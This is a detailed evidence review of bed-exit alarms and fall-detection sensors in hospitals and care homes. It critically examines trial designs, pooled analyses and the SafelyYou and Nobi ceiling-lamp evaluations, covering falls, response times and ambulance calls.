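Shorr's team trained staff on half the units to use bed alarms and gave them technical support. The other units had alarms available, but nobody promoted them. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians, the trained units used alarms on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days and the other units on fewer than two. This difference had no detectable effect on falls or injuries.

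The trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because even the units that promoted alarms used them on only 6.4% of patient-days. Suppose that patients with an alarm fell twice as often as average and that the alarms prevented 30% of their falls. The fall rate for the whole unit would drop by only:

0.064 × 2 × 0.30 ≈ 4%

The trial could not have detected such a small change. Oliver, a visiting professor of medicine for older people in London, said in Medical Xpress's *Bed alarms not proven to prevent patient falls in hospitals, researchers say* (2012) that the question "has not been settled". The article suggested assigning individual patients, rather than whole units, to alarms.

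Sahota's team had already recruited patients for a trial of that kind between 2009 and 2011. They gave sensors to 918 patients, whose average age was about 85, and none to another 921. If a patient left the bed or chair for five seconds, a pager alerted a member of staff to the patient's location. The patients with sensors had 85 falls at the bedside, and those without had 83. Adjusted for time in hospital, the rates were 8.7 and 9.8 per 1,000 bed days, respectively.

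Minor injuries were more common with the sensors (24 compared with 16), but the ratio of 1.60 had a confidence interval from 0.83 to 3.08. There were two fractures with sensors and three without. Average costs were £799 higher per patient in the sensor group, and quality of life was almost the same in both groups.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a 35% reduction in falls, so it could have missed a smaller but still worthwhile one. Its confidence interval ranges from 34% fewer falls to 22% more. The sensors may have worked better at first. In the first two days, patients with sensors had a 40% lower risk of a first fall, but after five days their risk was 36% higher. Staff may have paid less attention to the pagers over time, but both differences could also be due to chance.

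AmbIGeM uses software to recognise risky movements from a sensor that the patient wears. Visvanathan's team tested it in a stepped-wedge trial, in which each ward starts without the system and switches to it at a different time. With only three wards, a new manager or an outbreak of illness on one of them could distort the comparison. Lee's review reports an odds ratio of 1.54 for falling at least once (CI 0.91 to 2.61), which appears to come from this trial. The estimate is in the direction of more falls with the sensors, but the interval also includes fewer.

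*Cost effectiveness and value of information analysis*, a later study of AmbIGeM, notes that the trial did find fewer injurious falls on geriatric evaluation wards. But this finding came from a post hoc analysis, one the researchers had not planned in advance. It is a good reason to run another trial on such wards, but not enough to justify buying the system for them.

### The pooled result that suggests harm

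*Systematic review and meta-analysis of clinical trials* (Cortés, Piñeros and colleagues, 2021) combined four hospital trials: Shorr's, REFINE and two small ones. Wolf and colleagues attached a motion sensor to one thigh of each of 48 patients. None of them fell, while three of the 50 patients without sensors did. Kwok and colleagues tested bed and chair sensors in a trial of 180 patients, but staff left many in the sensor group unmonitored.

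Across the four trials, 351 of 11,817 patients with sensors fell (3.0%), compared with 429 of 17,972 without (2.4%). The risk ratio was 1.19 (CI 1.03 to 1.37). Taken at face value, this means sensors increase a patient's risk of falling by about a fifth.

That conclusion is unreliable because 93% of the patients came from Shorr's trial. Shorr's team compared how each unit's fall rate had changed since before the trial, but the pooled analysis compares only the share of patients who fell during it. It therefore counts any existing difference between the units as an effect of the alarms. Without REFINE and Wolf's trial, the figures are 2.6% and 2.1%, and nearly all of those patients came from Shorr's trial. AAFP reports that the two groups of units had similar staffing and fall-risk scores, but the share of patients who fell could easily differ by half a percentage point even without the alarms.

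The pooled CI is also too narrow if the analysis treats patients on the same unit as unrelated, and Cortés and colleagues do not describe any adjustment for this. Patients on one unit share the same nurses, floors and routines. Shorr's units had about 1,730 patients each, so even a tiny correlation between patients matters. With a correlation of 0.001, the variance grows by a factor of:

1 + (1,730 − 1) × 0.001 ≈ 2.7

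Shorr's 27,672 patients would then provide about as much information as 10,000 unrelated ones. With that figure, the pooled ratio would be about 1.15 (CI roughly 0.94 to 1.41). The trials therefore provide no good evidence that sensors cause falls, and none that they prevent them.

### Trials in nursing homes

Stark's Swiss trial belongs in this group because of its design, but it was mainly about sleep and the cost of care among residents who had cognitive impairment and slept badly. A monitor in the bed recorded movements, warned nurses if a resident had been still for too long, and had an optional bed-exit alarm. On the comparison wards, the monitor only collected data. The trial lasted six months, and its cost analysis found no significant savings.

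The study does provide some evidence on whether monitoring replaces night rounds, one of the dangers in the worked example. In the first ten weeks, nightly checks per resident fell from 3.2 to 2.8 with the monitor in use, but they also fell from 3.7 to 3.1 on the comparison wards. Checks later rose in both groups. Nurses therefore do not seem to have replaced rounds with the monitor, although 44 residents are too few to be sure.

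Holmes's study had the most encouraging result. It followed 38 residents with sensors and 70 without, in a setting that resembled an ordinary care home much more than a hospital ward does. The size of the benefit is hard to judge. If the 1.6 fewer falls a month is the total for all 38 residents, the reduction would be about 30% at the average care-home fall rate, or about 6% at the rate in Bayen's dementia homes. Injuries did not differ significantly between the groups.

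Lee's review covers 20 systems in hospitals and long-term care. Of the nine studies that measured the number of falls, only Holmes's found a significant benefit. If none of the nine systems had any effect, there would still be about a 7% chance that at least one study would find a benefit with a p-value that low, so chance is a possible explanation but not the most likely one. The lack of random assignment is a bigger concern, because Holmes's study included only residents for whom sensors were feasible, and they may have differed from other residents in ways that affected their falls.

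None of the four studies that measured injuries found a significant reduction. In an Australian hospital study, the ratio for injurious falls was 0.56, but the confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 1.79, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a large increase. Lee's team rated four of the five randomised trials in their review at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

The systems' sensitivities ranged from 19% to 100%. Pressure sensors often detected more than 90% of their target events, but 30% to 40% of their alarms were false. Lee's team call all 20 systems "fall detection", although many warn that somebody is getting up.

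*Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care* (Mileski, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) is a more favourable review but adds little. It counted 57 points in favour of alarms and 61 against in 28 articles without considering how reliable each article was, so the count cannot show whether alarms prevent falls.

### Why the alarms may not have worked

The sensors may have prevented falls but also helped staff to record more of those that still happened. Lee's team give this as a reason for the higher fall rates in some sensor groups. Hospital incident reports are incomplete, and a 2015 Japanese study found that they omitted a quarter of the falls recorded in medical notes. If staff normally record 75% of falls, but 90% when a sensor alert brings them to the bedside, a true reduction of 17% would look like no change.

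This could have hidden a modest benefit in REFINE, where the staff who filled in the forms knew which patients had sensors. The researchers had tried to keep staff from knowing. The trial's protocol, *REFINE (Reducing Falls in In-patient Elderly)* (Vass, Sahota and colleagues, 2009), describes a test with a mixture of working and dummy sensors, in which four out of five nurses could tell them apart. Sahota's team doubt that recording explains their result, because the difference in recording between the groups would have had to be very large.

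Differences between wards could plausibly explain the pooled result, and possibly AmbIGeM's, but they cannot explain REFINE's, because its patients with and without sensors were on the same wards.

A simpler explanation is that the alerts come too late for nurses to prevent the fall. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites observations that nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to respond. With REFINE's five-second delay, a patient would have been up for about 70 seconds, long enough to walk 35 metres at a slow 50 cm/s. Someone whose legs give way on standing would fall long before a nurse arrived, even from just down the corridor.

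An alert when the patient first sits up would give staff more time, but it would cause more false alarms because many people sit up without going anywhere. In the same observations, 52% of alarms were already false. Shorr said in Health Facilities Management's *Bed alarms fail to reduce patient falls* that false alarms had led nurses to ignore many warnings, and that a patient might already have fallen when the alarm sounded.

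Staff may also have been too busy to respond. On REFINE's 28-bed wards, four nurses and aides were on duty overnight, with up to ten sensors linked to two pagers. The researchers also recorded 120 equipment problems in about two years. In 40 cases the equipment had stopped working, for example because someone had disconnected a sensor or removed its batteries. Another 51 cases involved pagers that were damaged, lost or otherwise faulty, and in the other 29 a working pager had been left on a desk, in a drawer or at someone's home.

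For bed-exit alarms, the most convincing of these explanations seems to be that they sound too late, because this would limit their benefit even on a well-staffed ward. But the trials cannot separate this problem from a lack of staff. Under the REFINE protocol, observers were to carry duplicate pagers and time the nurses' responses, but Cortés and colleagues note that there is no record of response times. If busy staff were the main problem, a home with more carers might get better results from the same sensors.

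### Taking alarms away

Between April 2023 and January 2024, Pu's team instead asked 18 hospital wards in Melbourne to use fewer alarms or none. The wards changed over in pairs, in a random order. All used pressure sensors, which could sound an alarm or page a nurse.

The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning whether the change increased falls by no more than an agreed amount. A committee of managers and clinicians voted to accept up to two extra falls per 1,000 bed days in return for the savings and quieter wards. This limit was generous, since the wards started with about ten falls per 1,000 bed days.

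Fewer alarms led to an estimated 0.22 extra falls per 1,000 bed days, with an upper limit of 2.00, just inside the allowance. With no alarms, the estimate was 0.90 extra falls and the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial could not show that complete removal was acceptable. Patients on wards that removed their alarms said that alarms disturbed their sleep less often, but did not rate their sleep as better overall.

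The finding for reduced use is fragile. *BED ALARMS FOR THE PREVENTION OF FALLS IN HOSPITALS* (Haines, Pu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same trial, estimated 0.29 extra falls with an upper limit of 3.00, and did not show non-inferiority for either change. Pu's team explain that they replaced their planned statistical model because the data did not fit it. The result narrowly showed non-inferiority, and only in the later analysis, so hospitals should not rely on it alone.

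The injury figures are another reason for caution. The starting rate was about 2.5 injurious falls per 1,000 bed days. After adjustment, wards had 0.67 more with fewer alarms (CI −0.29 to 1.64) and 0.75 more with none (CI −0.19 to 1.68). Both intervals include no difference, but they are also consistent with alarms preventing a meaningful number of injuries.

Many wards did not follow the plan. Those assigned to reduce alarms were within the target range in only 22 of 45 monthly measurements, and those assigned to remove them reached zero in 29 of 45. Before the trial, the share of patients with an alarm ranged from 3% to 24% across wards, so most patients' care would not have changed even if staff had followed the plan exactly.

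A trial of removing alarms in care homes could be a stronger test, because more people there have them. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, a 2026 review, cites reports of homes where 21% to 75% of residents had alarms before efforts to reduce their use.

Another hospital trial may add evidence on falls. Its protocol, *Alarm with care*, describes a plan to help 30 American hospital units use fewer alarms and to compare intensive coaching of staff with a lighter version. The main outcome is how often staff use alarms, but the trial also tracks falls and injuries as safety checks. UC Davis' *De-Implementing Fall Prevention Alarms in Hospitals* lists the trial as in progress and closed to new participants, and BiotechHunter's *Choosing Wisely* gives August 2026 as the planned end date.

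### Finding the causes of falls without sensors

The best result for preventing falls in care homes comes from a programme without sensors. In *Multifactorial falls prevention programme compared with usual care in UK care homes*, Logan, Horne and colleagues (2021) report the FinCH trial, which followed 1,657 residents of 84 homes. The researchers randomly assigned 39 homes to the programme and 45 to usual care.

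Falls specialists gave an hour's training to 71% of staff, including cooks and gardeners. Each home appointed a falls champion. Staff then went through a checklist for each resident and acted on what they found, for example by improving the lighting, asking for a medication review or offering more drinks to a dehydrated resident. They also used a chart to look for patterns in past falls.

The main comparison covered the fourth to sixth months, when homes with the programme had 43% fewer falls (ratio 0.57, CI 0.45 to 0.71). Their residents had already been falling less often before the trial. The ratios in this table allow for that difference:

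| Days after assignment | Falls per 1,000 resident-days, programme | Falls per 1,000 resident-days, usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–90 | 6.9 | 10.2 | 0.74 (0.60 to 0.92) |
| 91–180 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 0.63 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| 181–270 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 0.91 (0.74 to 1.12) |
| 271–360 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 0.93 (0.71 to 1.22) |

A 37% reduction is therefore a fairer estimate than 43% for the main period. In a home with 40 residents and the usual-care fall rate, a 37% reduction would mean about 14 fewer falls in three months. The programme cost £191 for each fall it prevented over the year.

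Much of the benefit seems to have come from preventing repeat falls. The share of residents who fell was only slightly lower, at 27% compared with 30%, but those who fell averaged 1.8 falls instead of 2.9. This makes sense for a programme that looks for the cause of each fall.

The effect had largely disappeared after six months. Logan's team suggest that staff may have become less aware of falls, or that too few residents remained in the study to show a difference. In the second half of the year, nine residents with the programme had fractures, compared with 26 without it. But there was no such difference in the first half, when the programme had its clearest effect on falls, so the later result may be due to chance.

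Care staff recorded the falls and knew whether their home had the programme. This could have biased the result, although training that draws attention to falls seems more likely to increase reporting than reduce it.

FinCH suggests that staff can prevent more falls by dealing with the cause than by hurrying to the bedside. It does not show that alerts are useless, because it did not test them, and homes in both groups could presumably keep any alarms they already had. If a resident gets up at five every morning because she needs the toilet, a bed alarm calls someone once she is already on her feet, while a care assistant who takes her to the toilet at half past four removes the reason for the risky walk.

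Sensors could still help with such a programme. Most falls have no witness, so a record of when and where each one happened would make the pattern chart more complete. A useful trial would give the training to every home and add sensors in half of them, to test whether the extra information prevents more falls than the training alone.

### Falls prevented and time on the floor

The hospital trials counted falls but did not report time on the floor, which fall detectors are mainly meant to shorten. A response after 65 seconds is usually too slow to steady someone who has stood up, but it greatly shortens the time on the floor for someone who would otherwise lie there until the next round.

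In the earlier 40-room example, the detector greatly reduced the time people spent on the floor but prevented no falls, so a trial that counted only falls would have found no effect. REFINE could have missed such a benefit, because its alerts may have brought help sooner to some patients who fell.

This does not mean that fall detection works. Although the fall counts are not relevant to fall detectors, the problems hospital staff had in responding are, because lost pagers and ignored alarms would also delay help for a person on the floor.

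A proper test would have to measure time on the floor in both groups. Researchers could put sensors in every room and randomly assign half the rooms to immediate alerts. The other half could have delayed alerts, for example after 20 minutes, because it would be hard to justify recording a resident on the floor without ever alerting staff. The trial could then compare how many falls in each group led to at least 20 minutes on the floor.

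Such a trial would need to be fairly large. If 8% of falls led to an hour or more on the floor, as in the institutions Fleming and Brayne studied, researchers would need about 550 falls in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 4%. At 1.7 falls per resident a year, they would have to follow about 320 residents in each group for a year, and more to allow for repeat falls and similarities between residents of the same home. A trial with a shorter threshold, such as 20 minutes, should need fewer residents because more falls would reach it.

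One registered trial concerns fall detection in dementia care. SafelyYou's *Fall Detection and Prevention for Memory Care Through Real-time Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan to randomly assign 460 people to either cameras with a human reviewer or no camera detection. The company's earlier pilots had reported large reductions in falls. The registry lists the trial's status as unknown, which means that its planned completion date has passed and the sponsor has not updated the entry for at least two years.

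That design would make a fair comparison difficult. Cameras find falls that staff would otherwise miss, so the group with cameras could appear to fall more often even if the system helped. In the group without cameras, nobody could accurately measure how long a resident spent on the floor after an unwitnessed fall. The entry also describes the trial as double-blind, but staff who received the alerts would know which residents had cameras. Fractures treated in hospital would be a fairer outcome, because hospital records would cover both groups equally.

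## Evaluations of systems in use in care homes

Many care homes have installed fall detectors without the kind of trial described above. Companies, councils and NHS bodies have evaluated some of these installations. The evaluated systems used cameras, optical ceiling lights, radar or sound sensors, but not LiDAR or thermal arrays. Most of the evaluations compare homes before and after installation, so the effects of other changes during that time could be mistaken for effects of the system.

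### Time to help with SafelyYou cameras

Bayen's team introduced the SafelyYou cameras in three steps. For the first two months the cameras recorded falls, but staff did not regularly see the recordings. For the next four months staff received recordings to review each week. In the last four months the system began phoning staff as soon as it detected a fall.

Staff recorded 436 falls by the 66 residents, including falls in bathrooms and common areas, where there were no cameras. Complete timings exist for 253 falls:

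| Period | Falls timed | Minutes until help came, mean (median) | Minutes on the floor, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 26 | 35.3 (7.6) | 43.2 (23.3) |
| Weekly review | 86 | 15.9 (2.4) | 22.9 (11.5) |
| Immediate alerts | 141 | 7.0 (2.8) | 13.6 (9.3) |

The average wait for help fell by 28 minutes, but 19 minutes of that drop came before immediate alerts began. The median wait was slightly longer with immediate alerts than with weekly review. Staff watched the weekly recordings days after the falls, too late to reach those residents sooner, so something else must have shortened the wait. Bayen's team suggest that staff changed their routines after watching the recordings, for example by adding rounds for residents at high risk. Staff may also have responded faster because they knew a camera would show when they arrived.

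Immediate alerts seem to have helped most with the longest waits. Before they began, one resident waited more than three and a half hours. Afterwards, no resident spent more than an hour on the floor after any of the 141 timed falls, so the true share of falls with waits that long was probably below about 2%. This result covers only falls that the cameras detected. Missed falls have no recorded times and are the most likely to leave someone waiting.

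The size of the improvement is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 19.6 to 37.1 minutes for the reduction in waiting time, but this seems to have been calculated as if waits varied equally in both periods. They varied about five times as much in the first period, and allowing for this widens the interval to about 9 to 48 minutes.

The early falls may also have come from a different mix of homes. The cameras timed about 13 falls a month in the first period and 35 a month in the last, probably because more cameras were working by then. Staff took longer to arrive in the two homes that specialised in dementia care than in the four units within larger assisted-living homes. If the specialist homes accounted for a larger share of the early falls than of the later ones, that would explain part of the improvement.

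All ten authors had worked for SafelyYou, advised it or owned its shares, and one was its chief executive. American public research agencies funded the study. Nobody without a stake in the product checked the timings, though the company's involvement does not make them wrong.

### Emergency visits after filmed falls

A recording can also help staff decide whether a resident needs an ambulance. *Real-Time Video Detection of Falls in Dementia Care Facility* (Xiong, Bayen and colleagues, 2019) compared 55 residents who had SafelyYou cameras with other residents of the same six homes over three months. It reported 75% fewer visits by emergency crews and 80% fewer visits to the emergency department.

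Those percentages compare the total number of visits in each group, although the groups differed in size and in how often people fell. The residents with cameras had 83 falls and the others had 147. The homes had 193 residents, so if the comparison group was everyone who did not enrol, it had 138 people. The same visits then give three different results:

| Comparison | Emergency crew visits | Emergency department visits |
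|---|---|---|
| Total visits | 52 and 13: 75% fewer | 36 and 7: 81% fewer |
| Visits per 100 falls | 35.4 and 15.7: 56% fewer | 24.5 and 8.4: 66% fewer |
| Visits per 100 residents | 38 and 24: 37% fewer | 26 and 13: 51% fewer |

The first row is misleading because a group less than half the size would normally have fewer visits. The second is better but may still exaggerate the benefit. Cameras pick up residents lowering themselves to the floor and minor falls that staff would otherwise miss, and both are counted as falls but need no ambulance.

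Counting visits per resident avoids both problems. By that measure, the reductions could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for emergency department visits runs from about 78% fewer to 10% more. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because some families had declined a camera when their relative was not yet at risk of falling.

Xiong and colleagues do not report what happened to the residents who stayed in the home. Fewer hospital trips are good for residents only if staff did not overlook injuries. All nine authors owned shares or share options in SafelyYou. The study also appears to cover the same homes as Bayen's in the same summer, so it does not independently confirm Bayen's findings.

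### Nobi ceiling lights in Lancashire and South Cumbria

The largest evaluation is *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria* (Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The Nobi light is a ceiling lamp that recognises falls with optical sensors and computer vision. If a resident falls, the lamp asks whether they are all right. If the resident calls for help or does not answer, it sends staff a message and a picture. Residents can choose a full image, a stick figure or no image. The lamp also lights up softly when someone gets out of bed, and can warn staff that someone is sitting on the edge of the bed.

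Public accounts differ on the number of homes because they count different things. NHS Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB's *AI ceiling light reduces falls* (2026), an announcement by the NHS body that paid for the lamps, gives 80 homes. Lancaster University's press release, *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third*, gives 79. The university's slides, *Independent Evaluation of the Nobi lamp pilot in Lancashire and South Cumbria*, report that 68 homes could provide data from the lamps and 57 were included in the analysis of ambulance calls. According to the full report, the other 11 had no recorded calls. This is unexpected because the homes were chosen for their high number of calls, so some records may have been matched incorrectly.

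The evaluation is independent of Nobi, though the company supplied the data from the lamps. It is less independent of the NHS programme, whose staff ran the installation, collected much of the other data and co-wrote the report. University researchers did the analysis.

#### How the lamps counted falls

Each lamp first ran in a "learning mode", recording falls without alerting staff, before its alerts were switched on. For the 628 residents who were there for both stages, the learning mode lasted 36 days on average. The main result compares those weeks with the months that followed, and does not use any count of falls from before installation.

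In learning mode, the lamps recorded 1.85 falls per resident per month. The rate later dropped to 1.06, but part of that decline reflected differences in dates and residents. After adjusting for both, the researchers estimated a reduction of about 32%, equivalent to a drop from 1.85 falls per resident per month to about 1.28.

The lamps counted falls in both periods, so falls that staff would have missed do not distort the comparison. However, the way the lamps counted may have changed. In learning mode, they were still mapping the room and learning how the resident moved. Once alerts began, Nobi adjusted the settings for individual residents, and staff could pause a lamp while they cleaned. These differences should make false detections less common in the second period.

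Suppose a group of lamps recorded 100 "falls" in learning mode, of which 35 were false. If better settings then removed 32 of the false ones, the count would drop by 32% even though residents fell just as often.

The counts are high enough to make this a serious concern. A rate of 1.85 a month is about 22 falls a year, compared with an average of 1.7 in care homes and about eight in Bayen's dementia homes. These residents were at unusually high risk, but the lamps also recorded some events as falls that were not. The manager of Kendal Care Home said a lamp reported a fall when a man with Parkinson's disease knelt to look under his bed. The report does not say whether anyone removed such events before the analysis.

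Staff also practised with simulated falls while the lamps were in learning mode. A home with ten lamps would have recorded about 22 falls in 36 days, so five practice falls left in the data would make up almost a quarter of the total. Poor wi-fi could have lowered the count, because lamps had to reach a reliable connection before alerts began and may have missed more real falls during learning mode.

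#### How the lamps measured response time

The lamps also measured response time, which Capstick and colleagues define as the time staff took to assist the resident. The average fell from 11 minutes in learning mode to 2.99 minutes with alerts, and the adjusted reduction was about nine minutes. The paper does not explain how the lamps detected that help had arrived. The shortest times were about a second, presumably because somebody was already in the room.

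Help very likely came faster, because the lamps had sent staff no alerts in learning mode. But the alerts may not be the only reason, because every month the programme team identified homes that took more than ten minutes to respond and offered them support. A home that buys the lamps without this supervision might see a smaller improvement.

The average also does not show the long waits that matter most. The longest recorded response took 338 minutes in learning mode and 362 minutes (about six hours) with alerts. The report does not give the share of falls with a response time of over an hour, so it cannot show how much the lamps reduced long lies. It also does not measure sensitivity, because nobody independently counted the falls the lamps missed. Nobi's pilot homes had reported 100% accuracy, but some staff in the larger evaluation said the lamps had missed falls, possibly because of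 poor wi-fi.

#### One home with a comparison group

At Kendal Care Home, the researchers compared 21 residents who had lamps with 80 who did not. They used the home's incident reports for three months before and after installation, so the comparison does not depend on the lamps' count of falls.

Falls did not decrease in the rooms with lamps. Before installation, residents there averaged 0.63 falls a month, and the researchers' model implies about 0.66 afterwards. (The report labels these figures daily, but they match the home's total of 117 falls only if they are monthly.) In the other rooms, the rate rose from 0.30 to about 0.55. The researchers concluded that the lamps had protected residents from an increase that affected the rest of the home.

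That may be right, but the two groups were very different. Of the residents who received lamps, 95% had a neurological condition such as dementia, compared with about 60% of the others. More than half of the residents without lamps had not fallen in the first three months, so their fall rate had far more room to rise.

### Why the worst homes tend to improve

The NHS programme chose homes with many ambulance calls for falls, at least 22 per 100 beds in six months. Each home's manager then chose the residents who seemed most likely to fall. This is a sensible way to share out 800 lamps, but it makes their effect harder to measure.

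The difficulty is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high count to be followed by a more ordinary one. If 100 identical homes each average ten ambulance calls every six months, about 21 of them will have 13 or more calls in a given half-year by chance alone, and those 21 will average about 14.5. If those 21 homes then receive lamps that do nothing, they will still average ten calls in the next half-year, an apparent reduction of 31%.

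In reality, some homes have high rates every year because their residents are frailer, and those homes would improve less by chance. Even so, a large improvement in the worst homes is weak evidence that the lamps work unless similar homes without lamps improved less.

The problem probably affects the lamps' count of falls less than it affects the ambulance figures. Learning mode began after the homes had been chosen, so some of the bad luck that got them chosen should already have passed. But a bad spell can last longer. For example, a resident who was falling because of an infection when a manager chose her might have kept recovering throughout learning mode and beyond. The researchers compared each resident with herself, but this does not remove the effect.

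### Fewer ambulance calls, or a return to normal?

The researchers compared the change in ambulance calls at the 57 homes with lamps to the change at 371 homes without them. This comparison accounts for trends that affected the whole region.

| Type of call | Monthly calls per home before lamps | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 6.58 | −1.48 | 0.053 |
| Resident taken to hospital | 3.56 | −0.84 | 0.040 |
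| Crew treated the resident in the home | 1.72 | −0.37 | 0.302 |
| Advice by phone only | 1.30 | −0.27 | 0.151 |

The widely quoted 23% reduction, in the first row, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, a p-value below 0.05. The reduction in hospital trips, about 24%, narrowly meets it, but the p-value implies a confidence interval from about 1% to 46%. The university's press release does not mention this uncertainty, but the full report states that the results do not definitively show that the lamps reduce ambulance calls.

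The comparison homes do not control for regression to the mean, because they were not chosen for having many calls. The baseline ambulance records probably overlap with the months that the programme used to choose homes. The researchers also noticed signs of improvement just before the lamps began to send alerts. They suggest that training had already changed how staff worked, but regression to the mean would also produce a drop before the start.

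There is another reason to think 23% is too high. The lamps covered only about 22% of bedrooms, while the ambulance figures include calls for every resident and every reason. Suppose the residents with lamps accounted for half of a home's calls, and that half of their calls were for falls. That makes about 1.6 calls a month:

6.58 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6

A 32% reduction in falls would prevent about 0.5 of these calls, far fewer than the estimated 1.48. To make up the difference, staff would have had to use recordings to avoid almost nine in ten of the remaining calls. The lamps may well have prevented some calls, but probably not that many.

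The financial savings depend on the same estimate. The press release gives an annual saving of £16,110 to £33,606 per home, but this leaves out the cost of the lamps, about £7,510 a year. With that cost subtracted, the saving in the full report is £8,601 to £26,096. The researchers had no hospital records, so they made assumptions about how long residents would have stayed in hospital.

### Cornwall and the county-wide decline

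Cornwall Council's *Sensor based falls prevention technology pilot* describes a smaller evaluation with a less favourable result. Nine homes joined and seven finished installing a system in 2024. Each chose one of four products, including ceiling-mounted optical systems, sound and motion sensors, and room sensors combined with wearable devices. The researchers compared ambulance records going back to April 2021 from these seven homes with those from the rest of the county's 183 care homes.

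Falls and ambulance calls for falls had been declining across Cornwall since before the pilot, and the seven pilot homes followed the same trend. Without the other homes' records, this decline could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the technology. The evaluation concluded that any direct effect was "at best modest".

Part of the trend arose because the ambulance service had, since early 2023, resolved more calls by phone instead of sending a crew. A home could therefore have fewer ambulance visits even if its residents fell as often as before. This is less of a problem for the Lancashire figures, because the comparison homes used the same ambulance service and the researchers counted phone advice separately.

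Data from seven homes using four products cannot rule out a benefit from any one product. Several promising results came from the same ceiling-mounted system, but three homes recorded only one fall each during their trial period and another recorded none. With so few falls, a change from two to one is a 50% reduction and could easily be luck. Hospital admissions after falls improved slightly from July 2024, but those numbers were also small.

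Staff described clear differences in reliability between systems, though the evaluation did not measure sensitivity or response times. They found the ceiling-mounted system's alerts timely and informative. Televisions and radios set off other systems, and creaky floors made some difficult to place in older buildings. False alerts and missed detections reduced staff trust. Cornwall Council recommends checking each building before installation and limiting future trials to one or two products.

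### Suffolk, Dorset and Istanbul

Three other evaluations are useful but too small or too loosely designed to support firm conclusions. THIIS, a trade magazine, reports on an NHS evaluation of Nobi lights in Suffolk. BCP Council (2026) reports the results of a pilot of sound and motion sensors in Dorset. *The effectiveness of a fall detection device in older nursing home residents* (Can, Tufan and colleagues, 2024), an Istanbul study, tested a radar device and is the only one of the three with a comparison group.

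| Place | System and setting | Speed of help | Falls | Hospital and ambulance use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffolk | Nobi lights in 87 rooms of seven homes | Staff reported responding faster | Recorded falls rose | "Up to" 75% fewer hospital visits and 65% fewer ambulance calls |
| Dorset | Sound and motion sensors in six homes | No times given | 49% fewer | 79% fewer hospital transfers and 64% fewer ambulance calls |
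| Istanbul | Radar for 13 residents, none for another 13 | Prompt help after the one fall with radar | One with radar, two without | One death, unrelated to a fall |

The magazine's article omits the rise in recorded falls in Suffolk, but Capstick and colleagues mention it in their review of earlier work. The Suffolk evaluators attributed the rise to the lamps detecting falls that staff would have missed. The same product therefore appeared to increase falls in one county and reduce them in another. The most likely explanation is that the two evaluations counted falls differently.

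The phrase "up to" also makes the Suffolk results hard to interpret. It might mean that 65% was the largest reduction in any one home, but Capstick's review gives 65% as the overall reduction in ambulance calls. The evaluation compared the six months before installation with the six months after and had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the lamps from a wider trend like the one in Cornwall.

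Dorset's reductions are also large, but they too come from comparing the same homes before and after installation. Four of the six homes also reduced their scheduled night checks, so some falls may have gone unnoticed, particularly if the resident got up without help and the sensors missed the sound. Days in hospital fell by 73%, less than the 79% fall in transfers, so the average number of days per transfer rose by about a third. This could be because staff stopped sending residents with minor injuries to hospital, although the percentages may be based on small numbers.

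In Istanbul, engineers installed radar devices in a randomly chosen half of the rooms on one floor, and a doctor who did not know which residents had the device checked the results against camera recordings. This design is better than most, but the study was far too small. At the usual rate, researchers would expect only five or six falls among 13 residents in three months, and there was one. The groups also differed by chance. Ten of the 13 residents without radar depended on others for everyday tasks such as shopping and managing money, compared with one of the 13 with it.

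The study is more useful on false alarms. Can and colleagues report 0.22 false alarms a day, apparently for all 13 rooms together, or about 20 in three months. With one real fall, the positive predictive value is about 5%, close to the 4% in the earlier example. Residents set off false alarms by stretching their legs out of bed, cleaners set off two, and a moving curtain set off one. The researchers did not count alarms caused by residents bending down to pick something up or to pray, so staff would have received more alerts that needed no action than these figures show.

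The Lancashire programme had fitted radar sensors from the same manufacturer in 2023, before it turned to Nobi. Homes reported that staff suffered from alarm fatigue because of frequent false alerts, and that the sensors created work without enough benefit. The Istanbul average of one false alarm every four or five days is unlikely to have caused alarm fatigue, so the sensors probably performed much worse in the Lancashire homes. This difference is a good reason to test a product in the building where staff will use it.

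### How staff used the recordings

The most convincing accounts of prevention involve staff who watched a recording and then removed a cause of falls. At Kendal Care Home, one man kept taking his suitcase out of the wardrobe, forgetting it was behind him and falling over it, so staff asked his family to take it away. In another Lancashire home, a woman had unexplained bruises. Recordings showed that she often fell at night and got herself back to bed, so staff turned on the lamp's night light and fitted a grab rail. They reported that she then fell much less often.

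Recordings can also reveal the medical cause of a fall. After one home obtained consent to use full images, staff saw that a resident was having fits before she fell, several times a night. Her GP changed her medication, and she had fewer falls. An alert without a picture would have brought staff to the room but might not have shown them why she was on the floor.

These are individual successes that managers chose to report, and a resident who has been falling every night might improve anyway. Still, the explanation is plausible in each case, and it resembles how the FinCH programme reduced falls without sensors.

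According to Capstick's review, monthly falls in the early SafelyYou pilot dropped from 12 to two after staff moved furniture and began to check high-risk residents every hour at night instead of every two hours. The effect of the recordings is hard to separate from the effect of the changes that followed, because hourly checks might have prevented some of those falls without any cameras. The pilot also had no comparison group, and the month with 12 falls may have been unusually bad.

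Staff in Lancashire used recordings to decide whether to call an ambulance too. One home used to call one after every unwitnessed fall by a resident taking blood thinners, because even a minor blow to the head could cause dangerous bleeding. Staff there now check the recording for signs that the resident's head hit something. Recordings can also reveal a need for help. In another home, staff answering an alert found a resident on blood thinners up and about. The resident denied having fallen, but the recording showed the fall.

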